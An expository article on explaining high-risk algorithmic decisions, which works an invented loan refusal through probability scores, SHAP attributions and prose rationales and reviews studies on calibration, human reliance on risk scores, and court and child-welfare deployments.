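# SHAP attributions, probability scores and natural-language rationales as explanations for high-risk decisions

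## One loan refusal explained in three ways

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of the interest in it comes from high-risk decisions, which seriously affect a person's money, health, liberty, work or education. Banks use models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate how ill a patient is likely to become, and payment companies to pick out transactions that look fraudulent. Often the model scores a case, and a person then decides what to do about the score in a decision that affects someone else.

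Few of these people have any training in statistics, and they may see one of three kinds of explanation. A probability score is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an outcome such as default will occur. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) attributions divide the prediction among the inputs, giving each a signed share. A rationale is a prose account of why the model gave its prediction.

A verdict alone is rarely enough. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraud analyst who gets only a yes or no, and so cannot tell which factors raised the alarm or how confident the model was. But more output does not always help. The paper also describes engineers who provide a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent account, while decision-makers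 still want to know why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data. It attributes this gap to data scientists having mostly built explanation tools for other data scientists.

### Two readers with different questions

The decision-maker, such as a loan officer, clinician or fraud analyst, uses the model's output to decide many cases and mainly has to work out when to trust it. A loan officer may have information that the model lacks. For example, she may know that an applicant's balance is low this month because he has just paid for a car. An explanation is useful if it helps the officer see that this fact matters. Decision-makers' needs also change over time. A doctor with a new risk-assessment tool first wants an overview of the system, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) points out, and later wants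 the reasoning behind one patient's score.

The decision subject, the person the decision is about, usually cares about a single case. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that an explanation should help this person understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what she could change to get a better result. They thought a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, could do all three. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

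It is less clear that one sentence can serve all those purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine how far counterfactual explanations help people detect different kinds of error in algorithmic decisions. The income example suggests that the answer will vary. If the bank has recorded the applicant's income wrongly, she will notice at once, since she knows what she earns. If the £45,000 threshold is unreasonable, the sentence tells her what income she would need but not whether that requirement is justified, so it gives her no means of objecting to it.

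People also have their own suspicions about a decision. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) describes a scenario in which a retired 67-year-old woman is refused a loan to renovate her home. The bank's system attributes the refusal to her credit score and financial history, and she wants to know whether her age or retirement played a part. A person's role is only a rough guide to what they will ask. Their aims can also depend on their familiarity with AI and knowledge of the domain, according to *Information That Matters* (2024).

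### The loan case

This example and its numbers are invented. A lender's model estimates the risk of default from three features of an application: whether the loan is long (L), the applicant's account balance is low (C) and the credit history is clean (H). The applicant has all three. SHAP measures a prediction against reference data, and the reference here is a single applicant who has none of the three features, with a short loan, a healthy balance and a blemished credit history.

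Three features can each take the applicant's value or the reference value, which gives eight combinations. The model makes a prediction for each. The lender refuses any application with a predicted risk above 0.40, a cut-off based on what a repaid loan earns and what a default costs.

| Features with the applicant's values | Loan | Balance | Credit history | Predicted default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
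| none | short | healthy | blemished | 0.30 | approve |
| L | long | healthy | blemished | 0.45 | refuse |
| C | short | low | blemished | 0.40 | approve |
| H | short | healthy | clean | 0.20 | approve |
| L, C | long | low | blemished | 0.80 | refuse |
| L, H | long | healthy | clean | 0.35 | approve |
| C, H | short | low | clean | 0.30 | approve |
| L, C, H | long | low | clean | 0.70 | refuse |

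The last row shows the applicant, whom the lender refuses. With the full table, a reader can check any explanation of the refusal against what the model computes. In practice, neither the applicant nor the loan officer would see such a table, and for most models it would be too long to print, because twenty yes-or-no features already make more than a million combinations.

The probability score explains the refusal with one number and the rule the lender applies to it. The applicant's predicted risk of default is 0.70, which is above the lender's limit of 0.40, so the lender refused the application.

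The SHAP explanation is a short sum. It starts from the base value, the model's average prediction on the reference data. With a single reference applicant, this is that applicant's prediction, 0.30. The Shapley formula then divides the difference between 0.30 and 0.70 among the three features by averaging each feature's effect over the different orders in which they could change.

| Item | Contribution to predicted risk |
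|---|---|
| Base value | 0.30 |
| Long loan (L) | +0.275 |
| Low balance (C) | +0.225 |
| Clean credit history (H) | −0.10 |
| Prediction for the applicant | 0.70 |

Given as a rationale, it might read like this:

> We refused this application because the model estimates a high risk of default. The main reasons are the length of the loan and the low balance in your account. Your clean credit history lowered the estimate, but not enough to change the decision.

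A loan officer or a language model could have written those three sentences, with or without seeing the attributions, and the text would look the same.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, simulatability and reliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the lender had told the applicant that her balance was too low for any loan. Many people would accept that, because a low balance sounds like a good reason for refusal. But it would be false, because the model assigns a risk of 0.30, well within the limit, to an applicant with a low balance, a clean history and a short loan.

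Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, since the judge will act on it. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation.

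Researchers instead test explanations indirectly. One common test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes, as it should if those inputs mattered. Such tests are only proxies for faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions across tasks and models, so faithfulness remains "an open validation problem". Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would ever be perfectly faithful and asked for a way to measure how faithful a method is, so that people could decide when it is faithful enough to use.

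Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output, or its response to a changed input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, the model's output and (in the treated condition) an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the case. For the loan, a counterfactual question would be what the model predicts if the same applicant asks for a short loan. The answer in the table is 0.30. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of question to compare attributions put into words with rationales that language models write about themselves.

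Reliance is how often people follow the model. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. One measure of reliance, described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the model's. Another, the weight of advice, is how far they move towards the model's answer. An officer who first puts the applicant's risk at 0.40, sees the model's 0.70 and settles on 0.55 has moved halfway. Neither measure captures whether the officer was right to move, because that depends on whether the model was right in that case. Of the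 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so there is much less evidence about professionals such as loan officers.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

An experimenter can evaluate an explanation by asking people to rate it, testing whether they can predict the model's output, or counting how many of their decisions are correct. There is fairly good evidence that these measures often disagree, so a questionnaire may not be a good substitute for a realistic decision task, even though it is cheaper to run.

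Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled comparison of liking and understanding in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people a series of jagged curves, each with a coloured band over the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used to classify it. The real signal was a peak or a valley hidden somewhere in the curve. For some participants the band covered the signal exactly, and for others the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 new curves, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

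| Overlap of band and signal | Mean prediction accuracy | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

At the two lower levels, people did barely better than chance, yet well over a third of them thought they understood the AI. Even with perfectly placed bands, where the average score was 69%, some people caught on while others stayed near chance. The 85% group scored 63%, but the study could not establish whether that was a real drop. Of the 23 people in the 100% group who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, only 12 could name the pattern. The task was deliberately abstract and used no real model, so the exact percentages should not be applied to loans.

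Hase and Bansal had found something similar with real models and 32 undergraduates. On tabular data about people's incomes, LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum, raised the students' accuracy at predicting the model by about 11 percentage points and was rated 5.4 out of 7. A display that combined several kinds of explanation was rated 5.1 but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions, although the sample was small and Hase and Bansal did not claim that the two are unconnected.

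Ratings can also miss differences in performance. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations with no explanation and with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. Actionable explanations significantly improved users' scores, but users' survey answers showed no significant difference. A related study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), concludes that nobody should rely on subjective ratings without an objective measure. However, its participants knew neither machine learning nor the task domain, and it cites evidence that domain experts' ratings are more useful, so loan officers' opinions may still be useful.

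*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a test of understanding could replace a test of decisions. The study used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level and was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, people had to predict the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals.

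In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation, and this time 63% preferred the ingredient list. When the recommendation was correct, the two explanations led to about equally good answers. When it was wrong, people still answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals, but only 48% of the time with the ingredient list. The prediction task had not revealed this difference, which mattered most, and most people preferred the explanation that helped them less when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks gave different results because predicting the AI's answer takes the mental effort of studying its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The participants were online workers judging meals with little at stake, but loan officers with a queue of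 applications also have reasons to skip explanations.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Such a system might serve a loan officer well, but the applicant, who wants to know why the lender refused her, would get a false explanation.

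## What a probability score says and how people read it

A classifier is a model that learns from past cases with known outcomes to sort new cases into categories, such as borrowers who will default and borrowers who will repay. A decision tree, one of the simplest classifiers, splits past borrowers into groups by their features and scores each new applicant with the default rate of her group. If the lender's model were a decision tree, the applicant's score of 0.70 would mean that 70% of past borrowers with a long loan, a low balance and a clean credit history had defaulted.

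Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data.

A number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. Suppose the lender replaced every score with its square, so that 0.70 became 0.49 and 0.20 became 0.04. The applicants would stay in the same order of risk, so the model would be just as good at telling them apart. But 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.49 would default.

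### Calibration

Scores are probabilities only if the model is calibrated, which means that among all cases with a given score, the outcome occurs as often as the score indicates. For defaults, the condition is:

P(default | score = s) = s

The left-hand side is the share of defaulters among applicants with score s, and the equation has to hold for every score the model gives. A single case cannot show whether it does. If an applicant with a score of 0.70 repays her loan, she may be one of the 30% with that score who would repay if the equation held.

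Suppose the lender lent to 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores and counted the defaults. For simplicity, these applicants have only four different scores. A reliability table compares each score with the default rate among the applicants who received it.

| Score | Applicants | Defaults the score implies | Actual defaults | Actual default rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 | 80 | 80 | 0.20 | 0 |
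| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 99 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 90 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of applicants with each score:

ECE = 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.029

Most models give far more than four different scores, so analysts usually group neighbouring scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with its default rate. The result depends partly on how they choose the bins.

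The effect of an average error of about 3 percentage points on decisions depends on where the gaps fall. The gap at 0.30 changes no decisions, because 0.30 and 0.33 are both below the lender's limit of 0.40. The gap at 0.45 does change decisions, because the score is above the limit and the true rate is below it.

Calibration alone also doesn't make a model useful. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 319 defaulted, so a model that gave all 1,000 a score of 0.319 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

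### Where the 0.40 limit comes from

The lender's limit follows from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Say that lending to someone who defaults costs 3 units, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 2 units in lost profit. If the probability of default is p, lending has an expected cost of 3p and refusing has an expected cost of 2(1 − p). The lender should refuse when lending is the more expensive of the two:

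3p > 2(1 − p)

5p > 2

p > 0.40

For the applicant with a score of 0.70, the expected cost is 2.10 for lending and 0.60 for refusing, so the lender refuses.

This reasoning only works if the scores are calibrated. The 200 applicants with a long loan, a healthy balance and a blemished credit history have a score of 0.45, but their true default rate is 0.35. Based on the score, the expected cost is 1.35 for lending to one of them and 1.10 for refusing, so the lender refuses them all. Based on the true rate, the expected cost is 1.05 for lending and 1.30 for refusing. Refusing all 200 turns away 130 people who would have repaid and costs the lender 260 units, compared with 210 for lending to them all.

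The lender may never discover this mistake, because once it refuses everyone with a score of 0.45, it cannot see which of them would have repaid. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same difficulty, called the selective labels problem, in bail decisions. If the judge demanded bail, the court cannot observe how the person would have behaved on unconditional release.

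The limit also depends on whose losses count. The 2 units cover the lender's lost profit, not the applicant's losses. If wrongly refusing someone counted as 8 units, the limit would rise to 8/11, or about 0.73, and the applicant with a score of 0.70 would get her loan, even though the model's estimate of her risk would not change.

### What the number leaves out

A probability score doesn't show the reasons for a prediction. In the loan case, two kinds of applicant have the same predicted risk of 0.30. One has a healthy balance and a blemished credit history, and the other has a low balance and a clean history. They would have to do different things to lower their risk.

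The score also does not specify the reference class, the group of people whose default rate it describes. For example, 30 of the 100 applicants with a score of 0.70 might have had low balances only because they had just paid for a car. If 9 of these 30 defaulted, their default rate was 0.30, compared with 0.87 for the other 70, of whom 61 defaulted. The score is perfectly calibrated for all 100 applicants but much too high for the 30 who bought a car and too low for the rest. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has just paid for a car should use the 0.30 rate and approve the loan.

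A score also does not show how much evidence it is based on. A score of 0.70 could mean that 70 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted, or 7 of 10. With 100 borrowers, a 95% confidence interval for the true default rate runs from about 0.60 to 0.79. With 10, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, which includes rates low enough that the lender should approve the loan. The lender might still refuse in the second case, since 0.70 remains its best estimate, but the officer would have a much stronger reason to look for more information first.

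*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and cannot be removed, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model. The interval around 0.70 reflects epistemic uncertainty, so more data on similar borrowers would narrow it, but whether this applicant will repay would still be uncertain.

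Finally, a score doesn't show when a case is unlike the training data. If the lender has never made a loan longer than ten years and someone applies for a thirty-year loan, the model will still return a score that looks like any other. The lender could run a separate check for unfamiliar applications, but staff would have to see the result alongside the score.

### Percentages and natural frequencies

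The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people reason better about risk when they see natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, instead of percentages. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, and a system flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 5% of honest ones, then out of 10,000 payments it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and 495 honest ones. Only about 15% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent, but a fraud analyst who sees just the percentages may conclude that a flagged payment is almost certainly fraudulent.

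The answer is easier to see with counts. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate payments. So 90 of the 585 flagged payments, or about 15%, are fraudulent. The percentages contain the same information, but the analyst would have to combine them with Bayes' rule instead of just adding and dividing.

A calibrated score already reflects this calculation, since it estimates the chance of fraud for the payment in question. Stating the score as a frequency can still help by making the reference class explicit. Unlike "0.70", the statement "Of 100 past borrowers with a long loan, a low balance and a clean history, 70 defaulted" invites the officer to ask whether this applicant is really like those borrowers.

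Whether the format changes decisions is less certain. Marusich and colleagues cite Gigerenzer's work as evidence that intuitive displays of uncertainty can be especially effective. They tested four displays on 600 people, each showing either a single estimate or a range, drawn as either a needle on a scale or a pattern of dots. They expected the range to do better than the single estimate, and the dots to show the range better than the needle, but neither the range nor the dots made a significant difference to accuracy. However, none of the displays presented the kind of calculation the fraud analyst faces, so the experiment does not test the main argument for natural frequencies.

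### Scores in the laboratory

An early experiment found that showing people scores changed whom they trusted but did not make their answers more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions and could then keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. Some also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was correct for similar individuals ("N times out of 10"). The researchers had checked that these figures matched the actual outcomes well.

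Confidence here means the probability of the more likely outcome, so it is never below 50%. It is easy to mix up with a risk score. For an applicant with a default risk of 0.20, the model would predict repayment with 80% confidence.

Participants who saw the AI's confidence figures switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see the figures switched at about the same rate whatever the confidence. So people read the figures sensibly, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

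Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the model found the same cases difficult. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Participants mostly agreed with the model already when it was confident, so there were few answers to correct, and their own answers were no better when it was unsure. Some participants knew the person's marital status when the model did not, but this made no significant difference. With only nine people in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

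Marusich and colleagues found such a benefit in a larger experiment with 445 people. Participants read descriptions of individuals, drawn from data on income, student performance or German credit, and made a yes-or-no prediction about each. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy a lot, and seeing the uncertainty as well raised it a little further, though that second gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty were also better at judging when their own answers were right.

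Very few people were more accurate than the AI, however. Of those who saw its uncertainty, 7 out of 148 beat it, compared with 2 out of 150 who saw only its predictions. Marusich and colleagues suggest that there was so little room for improvement because the people and the AI had the same information. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant may have information that the AI lacks.

It is also unclear how good the displayed uncertainty was. The researchers produced it by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measuring how much the model's predictions varied. They then checked it against the correct answers using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A lender cannot run this check for a new applicant, and the researchers say their method is not meant for real deployments.

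The check is also weaker than it looks. They treat low Brier scores for correct predictions and high scores for incorrect ones as a sign of quality. But a yes-or-no prediction is correct exactly when the predicted probability is within 0.5 of the outcome, which makes its Brier score, the squared difference between the two, less than 0.25. The pattern would therefore appear even if the probabilities were badly calibrated.

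People can also rely too little on a good model. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. The odds that they would adopt an answer that conflicted with their own fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence they had beforehand. The 76% figure described the AI's overall record, so it could not help them decide which answers to accept, although a score for each case can, at least in principle.

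### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how a score affects decisions in a working institution, which experiments with online workers cannot do. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people who have just been arrested. A court official then decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment, or to demand cash bail.

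The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It bases them mainly on age and criminal history. The scores are levels of risk, not probabilities, so an official cannot tell from a 5 how many such people in 100 go on to commit a crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation, which the official may ignore.

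In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the official a printout only when the case number was even. The printout included the scores, the recommendation and the supporting information on age and criminal history. The official always had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

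In the first 1,891 cases, the scores had little overall effect. Officials gave signature bonds to 705 of the 948 people whose PSA they saw and 705 of the 943 whose PSA they did not see. But Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed a slightly updated version of the data, found that officials agreed with the PSA's recommendations about 70% of the time without seeing them, and 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw them. In most disagreements, the PSA recommended cash bail and the official chose a signature bond.

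Randomisation also helps with the selective labels problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime if given a signature bond. If fewer of these people received signature bonds in one group, more of them must have received cash bail, so researchers can compare the two groups' errors without knowing the total number of errors. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 22.4% of people in the group without the PSA received a signature bond and went on to commit a new crime, compared with 21.3% in the group with the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of officials' decisions on any of the three risks.

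They also asked whether the court would have done better to follow the PSA's recommendations automatically. As with the lender, the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the officials' own decisions were preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those values the results were inconclusive, and they found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which following the PSA automatically was preferable.

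The final results cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores shifted decisions modestly. The table shows decisions about people with a score of 5 for new crime.

| Decision | PSA not available | PSA available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
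| Cash bail up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

But outcomes barely changed. Of the people whose PSA was available, 28% committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that it would deter only about 5% of the people arrested, so even a perfect score could not have achieved much. The trial is therefore good evidence that this score did not improve outcomes in this court, but weaker evidence about what officials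 would do with a more accurate one.

The trial's design may also have hidden part of the effect. The same officials decided cases with and without the PSA, so they might have applied what they learned from the scored cases to the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how case assignment can bias the estimated effect on decisions.

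A score may matter more when officials have less other information. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first release decision from files alone, without a hearing.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to wrong scores. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score ranks a child's estimated risk relative to others, and a 20 means the child is in the top 5%. The county showed a score only if it had enough information, which it did for 92.5% of reports. For the highest scores on one of the tool's two measures, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's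 approval to decide against it.

The fault made some of the model's inputs wrongly appear as zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores shown to workers.

The workers took the tool into account when choosing which reports to investigate. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but among reports whose recalculated score fell in the mandatory-investigation range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

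The workers also sometimes overrode the score. When the screen labelled an investigation as mandatory, they investigated in 66% of cases. When the label appeared only because of the fault, they investigated in 57%. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had good reasons for overriding the score.

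Still, workers followed more than half of the mandatory labels that were wrong, and outside the top range of scores they showed little sign of noticing overestimates. The study was retrospective, so it cannot show why workers departed from the score. They may have reacted to something worrying in the call without suspecting that the score was wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could hear the caller and look up the original records, which still contained the information missing from the score. Most people in the laboratory experiments had no independent source like this. The workers had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and it is uncertain whether newer colleagues would do as well.

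The tool did not explain its scores to workers or show them the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had, workers might have noticed the false zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

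## How SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs

SHAP attributions show how far each input moved a prediction, which a probability score does not show. They use a rule from game theory, published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for deciding how much each person should get when several people earn something together.

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) applied his rule to a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. Neither side can produce anything alone. Shapley imagined the players joining one at a time, with every order equally likely, and gave each player the average of what they add. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth $60 if one of them works the field and $90 if both do. If the landlord joins first, he adds nothing, because nobody is there to work. If he joins second he adds $60, and if he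 joins last he adds $90. He therefore gets (0 + 60 + 90)/3 = $50, and the peasants share the other $40 equally.

This is not the only way to divide a crop. Under pure competition, as Shapley noted, each peasant would earn what one more worker adds at full production. Here that is $30 each, which leaves $30 for the landlord. The argument for Shapley's rule is that no other rule has all of the following properties:

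- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- The dummy property: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the players take part in two games, their shares of the combined payoff are the sums of their shares in each.

Some authors list only three properties. In Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, for instance, the efficiency condition already covers players who add nothing.

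### From players to features

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Other researchers had already used Shapley's equations to explain predictions. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, describe a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature, and that within this family only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The first, local accuracy, requires the base value and the features' numbers to add up to the prediction, as efficiency does. The second, missingness, requires a feature that is absent from the case to receive zero. The third, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination.

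A popular method for decision trees, named after Saabas, lacked consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small models of disease risk. The first predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. The second is the same, except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so a cough matters more in it. The Saabas method follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each feature with the change in the prediction at its own split. If the four possible combinations of symptoms are equally common, it gives cough 40 points in the first model and only 25 in the second for a patient with both symptoms, because the second tree splits on cough first. The Shapley value for cough, which averages over both orders, rises from 30 to 35.

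Features usually cannot be left out the way players can, because most models need a value for every input. SHAP therefore fills in the "absent" features from the reference data. In the loan case, an absent feature takes the value of the single reference applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this a single-reference value function. With many reference cases, SHAP would average the model's predictions over them. A different choice of reference data can give different attributions for the same prediction.

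### The loan case by hand

The Shapley formula for the attribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, including the empty set.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| φᵢ | attribution of feature i | φ for L is the share of the long loan |
| d | number of features | 3 |
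| S | features that already have the applicant's values | C and H |
| s | number of features in S | 2 |
| v(S) | prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values | 0.30 |
| S ∪ {i} | S with feature i added | L, C and H |
| ! | factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to that one (0! = 1) | 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |

The second bracket is the marginal contribution, the change in the prediction when feature i switches from the reference value to the applicant's. The first bracket is its weight, the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Three features can be ordered in six ways. L comes first in two of them, so its contribution to the empty set has a weight of 2/6, or 1/3. Only the order C, L, H has C alone before L, so L's contribution to the set {C} has a weight of 1/6.

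The predictions in the next table all come from the eight combinations that the lender's model can receive.

| Feature added | Already changed | Prediction before | Prediction after | Marginal contribution | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | none | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | 1/3 | +0.0500 |
| L | C | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 | 1/6 | +0.0667 |
| L | H | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 1/6 | +0.0250 |
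| L | C, H | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 1/3 | +0.1333 |
| C | none | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 1/3 | +0.0333 |
| C | L | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 | 1/6 | +0.0583 |
| C | H | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 1/6 | +0.0167 |
| C | L, H | 0.35 | 0.70 | +0.35 | 1/3 | +0.1167 |
| H | none | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 1/3 | −0.0333 |
| H | L | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 1/6 | −0.0167 |
| H | C | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1/6 | −0.0167 |
| H | L, C | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 1/3 | −0.0333 |

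Adding up the last column for each feature gives 0.275 for L, 0.225 for C and −0.10 for H. These sum to 0.40, the difference between the applicant's 0.70 and the base value of 0.30, as efficiency requires. (The lender's limit is also 0.40, by coincidence.) If the model had a fourth input that never changed its prediction, such as the day of the week the applicant applied, the dummy property would give that input a value of zero.

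The clean credit history lowers the risk by 0.10 whatever the other features are, so its attribution is −0.10. A long loan adds 0.15 to the risk of someone with a healthy balance and 0.40 to the risk of someone with a low one. Together, a long loan and a low balance therefore add 0.25 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley formula splits this extra risk equally between them. The long loan (L) gets 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275, and the low balance (C) gets 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.225.

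Lundberg and colleagues also devised SHAP interaction values, which measure such shared effects separately. For the applicant, the values would be +0.15 for the loan alone, +0.10 for the balance alone, −0.10 for the history, and +0.25 shared by the loan and balance. An ordinary SHAP chart merges that shared 0.25 into the bars for the loan and balance.

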